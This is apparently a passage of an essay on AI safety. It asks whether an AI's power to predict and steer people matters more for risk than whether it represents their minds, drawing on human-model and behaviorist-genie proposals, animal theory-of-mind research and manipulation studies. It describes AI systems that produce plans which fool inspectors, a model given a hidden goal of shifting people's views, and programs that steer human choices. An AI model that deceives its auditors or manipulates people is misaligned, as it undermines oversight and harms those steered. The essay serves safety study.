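# Does an AI's power to predict people matter more for risk than whether it represents their minds?

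## What is claimed when an AI is called safer because it does not model humans?

A domain-restricted system is an AI built to work only in a limited field, such as physics or protein design, and to know little about people. Some AI safety researchers have proposed such systems as a safer way to use very capable machines. Such an AI might design a reactor part better than any engineer could, yet be bad at fooling the engineers who inspect the part, because fooling someone usually takes some knowledge of what that person will notice and accept.

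People who find it attractive to build AI that does not model humans have different reasons for thinking it safer. Some point to the absence of anything inside the system that represents a person's beliefs and goals, and others to its limited ability to predict and influence people. These two properties often occur together, but a system can have one without the other. A machine may steer people using accurate statistics or trial and error without representing a mind, or it may represent minds too crudely to steer anyone.

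### The transit system and the independent audit

The general case for avoiding models of humans comes from *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), an essay by Ramana Kumar, who was a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation. They imagine developers who have built an artificial general intelligence, a system with something like the full range of human abilities, and want it to design mass transit for a new city. The developers are not certain that the system is safe, so they run it in a sandbox, a closed test environment, on data about a made-up city, and then on stranger made-up cities to see how it handles unfamiliar conditions. Each time the output looks like a reasonable transit system, complete with metrics and arguments in its favour. The developers must then decide whether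 to use the system for the real city.

For Kumar and Garrabrant, the answer depends heavily on whether the developers used a model of humans in building the system. The inspectors have only their own judgement to assess a transit plan, so all they learn directly is that it looks good to them. If the system's knowledge covers only tunnels, timetables and passenger flows, the most likely reason a plan looks good is that it is good. If its knowledge also covers what inspectors like to see, the plan may look good because it fits their preferences, and they cannot tell which reason applies.

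This is a point about conditional probability. Write G for "the plan is good" and A for "the inspectors approve it". Then by Bayes' rule:

P(G | A) = P(A | G) P(G) / [P(A | G) P(G) + P(A | not G) P(not G)]

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that half of all plans are good and that inspectors approve 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. An approved plan is then good with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025), or about 95%. Now suppose the system has enough information about the inspectors to get 80% of its bad plans approved. With the same inspection effort, an approved plan is now good with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%. This probability could be lower still, because the calculation assumes that half of all plans are still good. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that a bad plan that looks good may be easier to compose than a good plan, in which case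 a system aiming at approval would produce more bad ones.

The developers want what the essay calls an independent audit. Kumar and Garrabrant describe the loss of independence using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another and is zero when the two are statistically independent. A human model raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgement used to audit them. They compare this to an exam. A mark reveals a fair amount about what a student knows if the student studied the material, but if the student studied past papers, it reveals skill at passing papers, and the higher the mark, the less safely anyone can read it as knowledge. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its connection with what it measures once someone optimises for the measure.

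Leaving out human models does not make the audit fully independent. When inspectors spot a flaw, the developers reject the plan, debug the system and try again. Over several rounds, this favours versions whose flaws the inspectors miss. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation and consider it weaker than optimisation inside the system, which happens far more often. They offer no measurement, and their view is plausible for a team that works through a dozen versions by hand but less so for one that automates the rejecting and retrying. Their concession still matters because it describes how a system with no information about its inspectors could produce misleading plans.

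### What Kumar and Garrabrant count as a human model

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish people's actual preferences, meaning what they would want on reflection, from the procedures by which people evaluate things, such as giving approval after a short look. Human models capture the procedures. Kumar and Garrabrant's example is a highly accurate machine-learning model that takes descriptions of outcomes and predicts whether a human would approve of each. Such a model can be a pure behavioural predictor, which maps observed circumstances and past actions to future actions without variables designed to represent beliefs or goals. The audit argument applies to it in full, because a designer can use it to search for plans that score well, and the inspectors' position is the same whether or not the predictor works by anything resembling psychology.

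Here, "human model" means any part of a system that carries information about how people think, choose or judge, whatever its form.

Their second worry is that even developers with a correct theory of safe AI may implement it wrongly. Kumar and Garrabrant would rather the resulting errors had nothing to do with human preferences. If a mistake leaves a system pursuing some objective without limit, they would prefer that objective to be abstract, like solving puzzles. An objective built from human values could come out with its sign reversed, so that the system pursued what people most want to avoid. A system that holds an accurate account of human values also gives outsiders something to threaten. And a good psychological model would help a faulty system work out what mistakes its overseers make and which loopholes they overlook. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design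 space," they write, meaning that a small change to the design could turn one into the other.

They also raise two more concerns, that a detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer and that it might bring agent-like subsystems with it. Keeping the system independent of information about humans helps with audits and bugs, they write, whereas these two concerns depend more on whether modelling people's preferences makes the system more likely to simulate something human-like. The distinction between information about people and likeness to people is therefore already in the essay, though they make it only in passing.

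Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that avoiding human models has costs. Human preferences are the obvious source of information about what would be useful, and a system without them needs people to specify each useful task precisely, a process that experience shows is fragile. They admit it is unclear how developers with a superhuman theorem prover or a machine for atomically precise manufacturing would use it to bring about a better future. Modelling humans may also be the best way to perform well at many tasks, and even abstract tasks contain some information about the people who set them. Kumar and Garrabrant do not present their arguments as decisive. They conclude that a project should decide early whether human modelling is a good idea, and then either do it very well or not do it at all. They also think an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world seems much less likely to develop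 human models than one trained on human text and video. By that standard, a large language model is a very poor starting point for avoiding human models, because it learns from an enormous body of human writing.

### The behaviorist genie

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had earlier made a proposal with a different emphasis. A "genie" here is an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks on command. The Arbital article *Behaviorist genie* defines its subject as an AI "averted from modeling minds in more detail than some whitelisted class of models". A whitelist permits only what is on it. The name alludes to the behaviourist psychologists of B. F. Skinner's time, who described what people did and avoided discussing how their minds worked.

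The genie would understand materials and machines extremely well. Its restriction is supposed to help with several dangers: deceiving and manipulating the programmers, simulating persons, runaway self-improvement, and reasoning about hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe in a way that lets their imagined demands affect what the AI does. Yudkowsky does not present the restriction as sufficient, because most of the other problems of building a safe genie would remain. He also calls it very severe, since it blocks several obvious ways of teaching an AI what its users want.

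Yudkowsky sketches two kinds of design. In the first, the AI detects when a modelling problem is about to involve modelling a mind, and handles it with a special class of permitted models. This requires reliably detecting every attempt to model a human, including when the AI models something that humans only partly affect, as they do much of the world. In the second, developers use known algorithms that do not improve themselves, and shape the system's abilities so that it never becomes very good at modelling people. Human monitors could approve each new subject before the AI takes it up, but keeping pace would be difficult. Yudkowsky imagines the system opening a new domain of human modelling every second, with a person having to check each one.

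A companion article, *Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015), discusses the general problem of keeping an AI from modelling one part of reality. This is hard because facts are connected. One example is an AI meant to predict everything in the world very well except the contents of one basement. It would probably construct something that was not technically a model of the basement but played the same role, because that would improve its other predictions. Another is a mathematician who must never know whether 333 is prime. The mathematician might also have to forget that a number whose digits add up to nine is divisible by nine, and it is unclear what would happen if someone asked for 3 times 111. Yudkowsky suggests that total ignorance may be unnecessary, since each exclusion has a practical purpose and a partial exclusion may be enough to serve it.

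Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, doubted the whole idea in a comment on the Arbital page. He wrote that he would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He also doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier, because he found it hard to imagine developers who could more or less control an AI until it started thinking about people. In that case, he wrote, something would be deeply wrong with the system and would probably cause harm in another way. The first objection is strong for any general-purpose product, but weaker for an AI built for protein design, whose buyers don't need it to know about people. The second is harder to dismiss, but it assumes that the restriction must make the AI safe by itself, while Yudkowsky offers it as one precaution among several.

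### The structural claim and the capacity claim

The behaviorist genie proposal limits what kind of model the AI may contain. Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal concerns how much the AI's knowledge and outputs have in common with human judgement, however the system stores the information. The two proposals therefore involve different safety claims.

The structural claim is that a system is safer because it lacks mentalistic representations of people. A mentalistic representation is an internal state that stands for another agent's belief, goal or intention, which the system treats as a cause of that agent's behaviour.

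The capacity claim is that a system is safer because its power to predict and influence people stays below a stated limit.

The structural claim can be true of a system when the capacity claim is false. This is the case for a system built around the approval predictor if the predictor contains no states that stand for beliefs or goals but is still accurate enough.

Both proposals combine limits on structure with limits on capacity, though neither states the dispute in these terms. Yudkowsky's leans towards the structural claim, because a whitelist of model classes restricts what is inside the machine. But he also says that an epistemic exclusion may permit only models that fall short of the greatest possible predictive accuracy. Arbital's list of requirements allows a somewhat better model of the programmers' intentions, provided it is "not good enough to psychologically manipulate the programmers",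 which is a limit on capacity. A later list of design principles from Yudkowsky's fiction, which a reader reposted as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, also combines the two. (Corrigibility is an AI's openness to correction by its operators; dath ilan is an invented world.) Its "Behaviorism" principle forbids modelling other minds "in predictively-accurate detail", which limits accuracy, but another passage recommends not modelling minds at all, which is a structural limit. The basement example counts against a purely structural reading, because if something that is not technically a model can serve the same function as one, certifying that the model is absent gives little protection.

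Kumar and Garrabrant lean towards the capacity claim, because they treat a crude statistical regularity about inspectors as equivalent to a theory of the inspectors' beliefs if it carries as much information. Information is not quite the same as capacity, though, since a system may store a great deal about people but have no means of acting on them, or may start with almost no information and acquire some by experiment. Their remark about a good psychological model helping a system to find loopholes could also support the structural claim if psychological models turned out to be much better at that than other predictors, which the essay does not settle.

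### Prediction, influence, manipulation and incentive

The capacity claim refers to both predicting and influencing people. Much of the writing on AI safety moves from these to manipulation, and then to the system's reasons for manipulating, without distinguishing the four.

Predicting people means forecasting what they will do. A program that forecasts how many people will take the train tomorrow predicts people, but it doesn't affect any of them if nobody reads the forecast.

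Influence is the change in people's beliefs or behaviour that a system's outputs cause. It does not require prediction. For example, a program that plays songs in random order may change its listeners' moods. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, observe that almost any AI in contact with humans will influence them, and that many are useful because they do. A program that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn faster would be pointless if it did not change the pupils' beliefs. A limit of zero influence would therefore rule out almost every system people use, so anyone making a capacity claim has to specify how much influence, over whom and in which respects.

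Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or by bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement. It can use only true statements. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone who wants to keep a friend off a flight can mention real, recent plane crashes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes manipulation, which influences people without their full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion, which uses honest argument. It adds that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice.

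Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. Some say the manipulator must intend the influence, while others think it is enough to pursue an aim and be reckless about the means. One definition of machine intent reviewed by Carroll and colleagues, which their co-author Henry Ashton based on ideas from criminal law, requires the system to foresee that its action will cause the result. If manipulation requires this kind of intent, a domain-restricted system that cannot predict people cannot manipulate them, so limiting prediction would be enough to prevent manipulation. If it doesn't, such a system could still manipulate people through habits that training happened to reward, without predicting their effect. The EU's AI Act addresses a related question, whether the companies involved must intend harm. According to the text on the European Commission's *Recital 29*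 page, the provider or deployer of a prohibited manipulative system need not have intended significant harm, as long as the harm results from the manipulative practice.

An incentive, by contrast, is a fact about training. In Carroll and colleagues' account, a system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives during training. They define this precisely with causal influence diagrams, graphs that link a system's decisions, the relevant parts of the world and the quantity that training optimises. The system has an incentive to control some feature of a person when a path runs from its action through that feature to its reward. A video recommender, for example, may earn more reward from users whose tastes have become easier to predict, which would give it an incentive to make their tastes more predictable. A system with such an incentive may still not act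 on it, for instance because training was too short or the data too limited for it to find the strategy. A network with random settings could also, in principle, behave manipulatively by chance, without any incentive.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports that how often a model tried to manipulate people did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. The nine studies had 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, who gave their view on a question of public policy, finance or health. Some then discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them one way, while a control group read one-sided information cards. In one version, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques; in another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. They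 counted the manipulative cues in the conversations and measured success by how far people's beliefs and choices shifted. This measure includes shifts from ordinary persuasion, so it does not isolate manipulation, but the result is enough to show that a system's record of rarely trying to manipulate people is poor evidence that it could not change their minds.

The dispute between the structural and capacity claims is about whether a domain-restricted system is safer because it has limited ability to predict, influence and manipulate people, and whether a lack of mentalistic representations ensures those limits. Neither claim is about incentives, so a developer who established either one would still have to ask what the training rewards. But capacity can affect incentives. Carroll and colleagues note that systems with little power over people will probably have little incentive to change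 them, since the attempt would seldom be worthwhile, and that systems that can influence people easily will often have such an incentive. Low capacity may therefore also weaken a system's incentive to influence people. A lack of mentalistic representations has the same benefit only if the system also has little capacity to influence people.

Whether a system represents minds and how well it predicts people are separate questions, which gives four possible combinations. Under both claims, the protein program in the table below counts as safer and the negotiating program does not. The approval predictor counts as safer only under the structural claim, and the story program only under the capacity claim.

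| | Predicts people poorly | Predicts people well |
|---|---|---|
| Does not represent minds | A program trained only on protein sequences and structures | A statistical formula that maps features of a transit plan to an inspector's yes or no, and is nearly always right |
| Represents minds | A toy story program that stores "Anna thinks the keys are in the drawer", sends Anna to the drawer, and contains nothing else about people | A negotiating program that infers what the other side wants and believes, and forecasts accurately which offers it will accept |

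## What separates predicting behaviour from attributing goals and beliefs?

The approval predictor and the negotiating program both predict people well, but only the negotiating program represents minds. We know this because the examples specify what each program contains. Observers of a real predictor usually see only its predictions, and a predictor with no variables for beliefs or goals can often make the same predictions as one that has them. Psychologists have argued since the late 1970s about how to distinguish predicting behaviour from attributing goals and beliefs, first in chimpanzees and later also in young children.

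### Sally and her marble

Theory of mind is the ability to understand or predict others' behaviour in terms of mental states. The classic test is the false-belief task, which developmental psychologists introduced in the 1980s. In the best-known version, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves. While she is gone, someone moves the marble to a box. A child who hears the story has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, and children who answer "the box" are going by where the marble is rather than where Sally thinks it is.

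Two different programs could pass this test by answering "the basket". The last-seen program contains a single rule, that people look for a thing where they last saw it. It predicts an action directly from an observed event, so it is a behavioural predictor. The belief program stores a variable for where Sally believes the marble is. It sets this variable to "basket" when Sally puts the marble there, and does not change it when the marble moves, because Sally is not there to see. It then predicts that Sally will look in the place stored in the variable. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that human participants can also pass by using the last-seen rule, without attributing any belief to Sally.

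Now suppose a friend phones Sally before she returns and tells her the marble is in the box. The last-seen program still predicts that Sally will look in the basket, because she last saw the marble there. The belief program changes its variable to "box" and correctly predicts the box. A programmer can make the two programs agree again by adding a rule to the last-seen program that a person who has been told where a thing is since last seeing it will look where they were told. The programs will disagree again if the friend speaks a language Sally doesn't understand, or if Sally knows the friend is a practical joker, until the programmer adds rules for those cases too.

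The belief program's author also has to specify that telephone calls change beliefs, and that calls from practical jokers may not, because labelling a variable "Sally's belief" does not supply that knowledge. But once the variable is set to "box", the program can predict that Sally will go to the box, that she will answer "the box" if her brother asks, and that an empty basket will not surprise her. The telephone rule added to the last-seen program covers only where she looks, so that program would need separate rules for what she says and what surprises her.

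Beliefs also have to combine with goals. Sally goes to the box because she believes the marble is there and wants it. If she wants to stop another child from finding it, the same belief might keep her away from the box. The last-seen rule has a goal built in, since it applies only to people who are looking for something. A program with separate variables for beliefs and goals can combine any belief with any goal, including pairs it has not encountered before.

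Language models answered written versions of the false-belief story correctly in early tests. Moore and colleagues cite later work in which models were inconsistent when researchers slightly changed the stories, which suggests that the answers did not come from a robust causal model of the characters. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a program with a belief variable would also fail on an altered story if it knew too little about which events change beliefs.

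### Chimpanzees and the behavioural rule

Researchers who study animals have the same problem, and they cannot ask their subjects to explain an answer. *Animal mindreading* (Heyes, 2014) describes an influential experiment that Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello published in 2001. A subordinate chimpanzee and a dominant one waited on opposite sides of an enclosure. A person hid food behind a barrier on the subordinate's side while the dominant's door was either open or closed. Both animals then entered, the subordinate with a head start. The subordinate got the food more often, and held back less, when the dominant's door had been closed. The same happened when the dominant could see where the food was first hidden, but its door was closed while the person moved the food to a second place. The researchers concluded that chimpanzees have some understanding of what others see and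 know.

Daniel Povinelli's group had difficulty reproducing results of this kind, but his and Jennifer Vonk's main objection applies even if the results are sound. In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk (2003) accept that chimpanzees form abstract categories of behaviour. For example, a chimpanzee recognises bristling hair and pursed lips as a threat display and expects a charge to follow. It could similarly learn that a dominant chimpanzee who was present and facing the food will probably go after it, and that one who was absent probably won't.

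They argue that a mind-reading animal would need such categories too. No animal can observe knowledge directly, so it would have to infer that the dominant knows about the food from something observable, such as the dominant having faced the food as the person hid it. To make that inference, it must already recognise the observable pattern, which is enough to predict what the dominant will do. Attributing knowledge adds a step without changing the prediction. A better-controlled experiment only replaces one observable pattern with another, so, they write, "control will chase control with no end in sight".

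As with the telephone call to Sally, someone can write a behavioural rule that matches any finite set of observations. Heyes thinks this is too easy, because researchers accept as a rival explanation almost any conditional statement that mentions behaviour and leaves out mental states, whether or not there is evidence that animals learn such rules. She thinks rival explanations should come from what psychologists know about learning. She is right that a behavioural rule needs its own evidence, but this does not show that the animals attribute knowledge.

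### Thirty rules or eleven links

The psychologist Andrew Whiten proposed an answer in the 1990s, before Povinelli and Vonk's article, and returned to it in 2013. His answer uses an intervening variable, an unobserved state that a theory places between causes and effects. Heyes illustrates this kind of variable with thirst. Going without water, eating dry food and receiving a salt injection all make a rat press a lever more often for water, drink more of it and tolerate a more bitter taste. A psychologist could record nine separate connections between these three causes and three effects. It is simpler to say that each cause raises thirst and that thirst produces each effect, which requires only six connections.

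Whiten suggests that an animal reads minds when, like a psychologist, it groups many different cues under one internal state, such as "she knows there is food here", and uses that state to predict many different behaviours.

Suppose six cues indicate that someone knows where food is, and five behaviours depend on whether they know. A predictor that connects every cue directly to every behaviour needs 6 × 5 = 30 rules. A predictor that connects every cue to one shared variable, and that variable to every behaviour, needs 6 + 5 = 11 links. In general, for n cues and m behaviours, the first predictor needs n × m rules and the second needs n + m links.

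A shared variable saves links only when there are several behaviours as well as several cues. With six cues and one behaviour, six direct rules are enough, while a shared variable would need seven links. The standard false-belief task involves predicting only one behaviour, where Sally looks, so it is poorly suited to showing the advantage of a belief variable.

The two predictors also learn differently. Suppose both observe that people go straight to the food after a seventh cue appears. The predictor with the shared variable adds one link, from the cue to that variable, and can immediately predict the other four behaviours, whereas the predictor with direct rules adds one rule, for the behaviour it saw, and can't predict the other four until it observes them too.

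The drawback of a single shared variable is that it can't describe every pattern, as thirty separate rules can. For example, it can't capture a cue that affects what people say but not where they go, because its value doesn't show which cue changed it. The variable therefore predicts well only where the different cues really do have a common effect on people.

Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Andrew Whiten's When Does Smart Behavior-Reading Become Mind-Reading*, summarises Whiten as conceding that a behavioural explanation is available at every level of complexity, but arguing that the mental one becomes more economical as cases grow more complex. Povinelli and Vonk have a reply to this argument, because their behavioural categories are themselves intervening variables. A mental state is more economical than thirty unconnected rules, but may not be more economical than one behavioural category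 that groups the same six cues.

The philosopher Kristin Andrews gives an example of such a category. In *Snipping or Editing?*, Andrews (2016) discusses a test proposed by another philosopher, Elliott Sober. It combines two earlier experiments, in which chimpanzees stealing food preferred an opaque tunnel to a transparent one and a silent trapdoor to a noisy one. Sober reasoned that if a chimpanzee has learned two unconnected rules, then, given the stimuli, its choice of tunnel should carry no information about its choice of trapdoor:

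P(silent trapdoor | opaque tunnel, stimuli) = P(silent trapdoor | stimuli)

If the same idea lies behind both choices, such as that the competitor might notice, an animal that makes one should be more likely to make the other, so the left-hand side would be larger.

Andrews replies that a chimpanzee could connect the two tasks using the idea of detection, which need not involve a mind, as when litmus paper detects acid. An animal that learned to avoid being detected, by sight or by sound, would show the same correlation as one that thought about what its competitor notices. Sober's test could therefore reveal a shared variable without revealing whether the variable stands for a mental state.

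Andrews reports that Povinelli, writing with Derek Penn in 2007, accepted a weaker standard, under which an animal has a variable for a cognitive state if it treats different-looking behaviours as one class because they result from that state. For AI safety, this standard is more useful. A system with a variable that rises whenever its overseers could find something out could avoid them equally well whether its designers called the variable "detection" or "seeing".

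### Tests with unfamiliar cues

A shared variable should help most with cues that are new to the predictor, so researchers need to look at the first few trials. In a 1990 experiment by Povinelli and colleagues, which Heyes describes, chimpanzees learned to trust a trainer who had been in the room when someone hid food over one who had been outside. Next, both trainers were in the room, but one had a bag over his head. Over 30 trials the chimpanzees favoured the trainer who could see, but in the first five they did no better than chance, so they had probably learned a new rule about bags during the test.

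Povinelli and Vonk suggested a test in which the animal knows about the cue only from its own experience. A chimpanzee puts a red bucket over its head and everything goes dark, then puts on a blue one and can still see. Later it must choose which of two people wearing the buckets to beg for food. It has never watched anyone behave with a bucket on, so it has no behavioural rule to apply, and Povinelli and Vonk would take a preference for the person in the blue bucket as evidence that it attributes seeing. Andrews objects that the chimpanzee might have learned that nobody can do much in the red bucket, without understanding that this is because the wearer can't see.

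Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) ran an experiment of this type in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*. Ravens hide food and guard it against thieves. The researchers taught each bird to look through a peephole into the next room and find food that a person had hidden there. They then gave the bird food to hide while a loudspeaker played raven sounds from the next room, which was empty. With the peephole open, the nine ravens finished hiding their food faster and returned to improve the hiding places less often than when the peephole and windows were closed. They did the same when another raven could watch through a window. No competitor was visible when only the peephole was open, so the birds were not reacting to a competitor's gaze.

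Bugnyar and colleagues conclude that ravens meet Whiten's criterion. The experiment is good evidence that something connects peepholes, windows and several guarding behaviours, but weaker evidence that the connecting state is like the human idea of seeing. The ravens did not significantly prefer hiding places out of view of the peephole, and nine birds are too few to show that they treated a peephole exactly like a window. Dogs may not make even this transfer, according to a later experiment reported in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*.

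Other experiments have tested whether apes use false beliefs to predict more than one kind of behaviour. *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (Bugnyar, 2017) discusses a 2016 experiment in which great apes passed a false-belief task that measured where they looked in anticipation. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* describes apes helping a person who was trying to open a box that he wrongly believed held his object. The apes chose the other box, which contained the object, more often than chance. When the person simply didn't know where the object was, they chose at chance, so it is unlikely that they were using a simple rule about people who don't know where things are. The helping task also requires the ape to combine a belief with a goal, because the ape can infer what the person wants from his attempt to open an empty box only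 if it takes account of what he thinks is inside.

### Dennett's Martians

All of these predictors, including the apes, have limited memory and experience. In his essay "True Believers" (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined Martians without these limits, who are so good at physics that they can predict everything humans do from the movements of particles. They don't need to think of people as having beliefs or desires.

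Dennett imagines Martians who watch a stockbroker order shares in General Motors and can predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone and every vibration of his vocal cords. He argues that they would still miss an objective pattern if they never thought of the broker as wanting the shares. The broker could have placed the same order in countless other ways, using different words and movements, with the same effect on the market. The pattern is that all these physically different events are orders for those shares.

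He also imagined a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. They overhear a woman on the telephone with her husband, who will be home within the hour and is bringing his boss to dinner. She asks him to buy wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction by calculating an enormous number of physical interactions. If the Martian did not know about beliefs and desires, the human's success with so little information would look like magic to it.

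In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett connected this with data compression. He held that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every detail. Describing people in terms of beliefs and goals produces some errors, but it is vastly shorter than listing particle movements. The eleven links that replace thirty rules are a very small example of such compression.

One objection is that the Martians lack nothing they need for prediction. They can calculate what would happen if the broker sent a letter instead of telephoning, or if anything else changed, one case at a time. Dennett can reply that they have no general account of why the results agree, but this is a failure of explanation, not prediction. The objection succeeds for beings with unlimited knowledge and computing power.

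In *Tracking and Representing Others' Mental States*, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill uses a similar imaginary being to make a point about logic. His "behaviour reading demon" has perfect knowledge of history, can classify behaviour in any way imaginable and predicts people at least as well as any mind-reader, but it is blind to mental states. Butterfill distinguishes tracking a mental state from representing it. A process tracks someone's mental state if it depends, and not by accident, on whether the person has that state. Someone can track what another person sees, within limits, by representing only that person's line of sight. Likewise, the demon tracks beliefs without representing them.

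The demon shows that accurate prediction does not logically require representing mental states. Butterfill adds that the demon is of little use for testing real animals, because their limits matter. He suggests that animals learn patterns in behaviour through general learning mechanisms, which struggle when unrelated events separate the parts of a pattern. The experiment with hidden and moved food involves several such gaps, so Butterfill thinks it unlikely that apes succeed by reading behaviour alone. This argument applies poorly to AI, because language models can connect words that are thousands of words apart and may easily learn patterns too spread out for an ape.

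Sober observes in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds* that philosophers have mostly responded to Dennett's alleged denial that mental states are real. That dispute is about what exists in the people being predicted, while the structural claim is about what exists in the predictor. A system could contain a belief variable even if beliefs were only a useful way of describing behaviour.

### Associative and causal theory of mind

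A system might have information about beliefs without using it as people do. Moore and colleagues distinguish two styles of theory of mind. Causal theory of mind means understanding mental states as causes of behaviour, while associative theory of mind means having predictive connections from cues about mental states to behaviour. Planning theory of mind is their term for using a causal understanding during an interaction to plan how to change someone's mental states.

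Suppose a program watches children and learns only that those who ask "Is my marble still in the basket?" usually go and look in the basket. If Sally speaks this sentence as a line in a school play, the program will predict that she will go and look. A program with a causal model will predict that she won't, because saying the line doesn't make her want to find the marble. Under ordinary conditions, the two programs would make the same prediction.

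In their introduction, Moore and colleagues define the associative style as a connection from mental-state cues to behaviour, but their later discussion describes it slightly differently, as connecting behavioural events with one another. A system that fits the first description could use the statement "Sally thinks it is in the basket" to predict her actions, while one that fits the second might have no information about her thoughts. A developer making the structural claim would need to say which description they mean. A system that only associates statements about beliefs with actions could still predict people well, but it has no mentalistic representation because it does not treat the belief as a cause.

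In their persuasion experiments, Moore and colleagues attribute the causal style to the human participants and the associative style to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They infer this from behaviour, as researchers do with chimpanzees. Researchers can also examine a neural network's internal activations, for example with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from those activations.

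### Whether accurate prediction requires beliefs and goals

The distinction between the structural claim and the capacity claim assumes that a system can predict people well without representing their minds. This may be true only in a narrow range of situations. A predictor that stays accurate in new situations might have to develop internal states that work as beliefs and goals, even if nobody designed it to have them.

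The argument begins from the assumption that people's circumstances affect their behaviour by affecting what they believe and want. Write h for everything that has happened to a person, m(h) for the beliefs and goals this has left them with, and b for what they do next. The assumption is then:

P(b | h) = P(b | m(h))

Sally ends up believing the marble is in the box whether she saw someone put it there or heard about it from a friend she trusts, so an accurate predictor must make the same prediction in both cases. If two histories leave her with beliefs that would make her act differently, it must make different predictions. A perfect predictor therefore has to group histories by the beliefs and goals they produce, except that it can ignore mental differences that never affect behaviour.

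This is still only a statement about the predictor's outputs. A table that listed every history separately would group them correctly without containing any belief variable. Ruling out such a table requires a further premise about limits. Just twenty events that may or may not have happened to a person produce 2²⁰ possible histories, or more than a million. No realistic set of observations covers them all, so the predictor has to treat unfamiliar histories as similar to familiar ones. An efficient way to do this is to use a shared state that many events can change and many predictions can draw on.

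A version of this argument already exists for chimpanzees. *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models* (2015) applies the criteria that statisticians use to choose between models to the models that chimpanzees themselves might have of each other, and concludes that mind-reading models give an animal an adaptive advantage. One such criterion, due to the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, scores a model as

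ln L − k

where ln L measures how well the model fits the data and k is the number of quantities that had to be estimated from the data. If each link counts as one such quantity, thirty direct rules must beat eleven links by more than 19 units of fit to get the better score. The penalty is there because a model with many adjustable parts tends to fit accidents in its data, which makes it worse at predicting new cases.

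This gives the convergence argument limited support. The penalty remains 19 however much data there is, while any real advantage in fit grows with the number of observations. If the thirty rules capture real details that the shared variable misses, they will score better once there is enough data. Modern AI systems learn from enormous amounts of data, so the penalty for complexity matters less for them than for a chimpanzee. The criterion also applies only to predicting new cases from the same source as the old ones, which is easier than predicting what people will do in new kinds of circumstances.

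The assumption about people is also questionable. Much of what people do is habit, and a predictor may forecast it very well from past behaviour. A program that predicts whether one inspector will approve one kind of plan has a single output and fairly stable inputs, so the argument gives no reason to expect it to contain a belief variable. The pressure to develop one should increase as a system has to predict more kinds of behaviour in more kinds of situations.

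If the convergence argument is correct, the structural claim partly supports the capacity claim, because a system that truly lacked mentalistic representations could not predict people accurately across a wide range of new situations. It might still predict them accurately in a narrow range, so the approval predictor would remain a problem. Developers also could not build a system that predicts people well in general but contains nothing that works as a belief or goal.

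If the argument is wrong, developers can't infer how well a system can predict people, even in general, from its lack of representations of mental states. They would have to measure that ability directly. Removing a belief variable might not reduce the ability, since the system could learn to make the same predictions in another way.

The animal research suggests that the difference between predicting behaviour and attributing goals and beliefs is more likely a matter of degree. In *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, Butterfill and Apperly (2013) describe something between a behavioural rule and a full belief, which Heyes sets out in detail. They call it registration. A person registers an object at a place if that is where they most recently encountered it, and they act as if the object is there. Like a belief, a registration can be wrong and affects every action directed at the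 object. But it is only a relation between a person, an object and a place, and it can't concern an object that never existed.

A program that tracked registrations would correctly predict that Sally will look in the basket. It would also predict many other things she might do with the marble, which the last-seen rule does not. It would fail after the telephone call, because hearing about the marble is not encountering it. A programmer could widen the definition of registration to include telephone calls, then letters, and then conclusions Sally draws herself. At each step the variable would come closer to a belief, but there would be no obvious point at which it became one.

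If real systems differ in this gradual way, a developer cannot support the structural claim just by stating that a system has no mentalistic representations. The developer would need to specify how many kinds of event may change a person-related state, and how many kinds of behaviour that state may help predict. To justify a particular limit, the developer would have to estimate how well a system within it could predict people.

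## Can a system steer people without representing their beliefs or goals?

The approval predictor is invented, but researchers have built similar systems. They trained small neural networks to predict what people would choose in simple tasks, then used those networks to change what people chose. Simpler programs steer people by trying different things and keeping whatever works.

### Two squares and fifty rewards

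*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) presents a general method for pushing people towards a chosen behaviour and tests it on three tasks. In one, a person repeatedly chooses between two squares on a screen. After each choice, a smiley or sad face shows whether it earned a reward of one US cent. The person never learns what the other square would have paid. Before each choice, a program sets which squares will pay so as to make the person choose one particular square, the target, as often as possible.

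*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) had proposed this task for a competition in steering choices. A session has 100 trials, and the program must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it can't steer people by giving the target more rewards. But it can choose when the rewards come. If it assigns a reward to the other square on a trial when the person picks the target, that reward counts towards the 25 but the person never sees it. If someone picks the target 70 times, there are 70 trials on which the program could hide the other square's 25 rewards.

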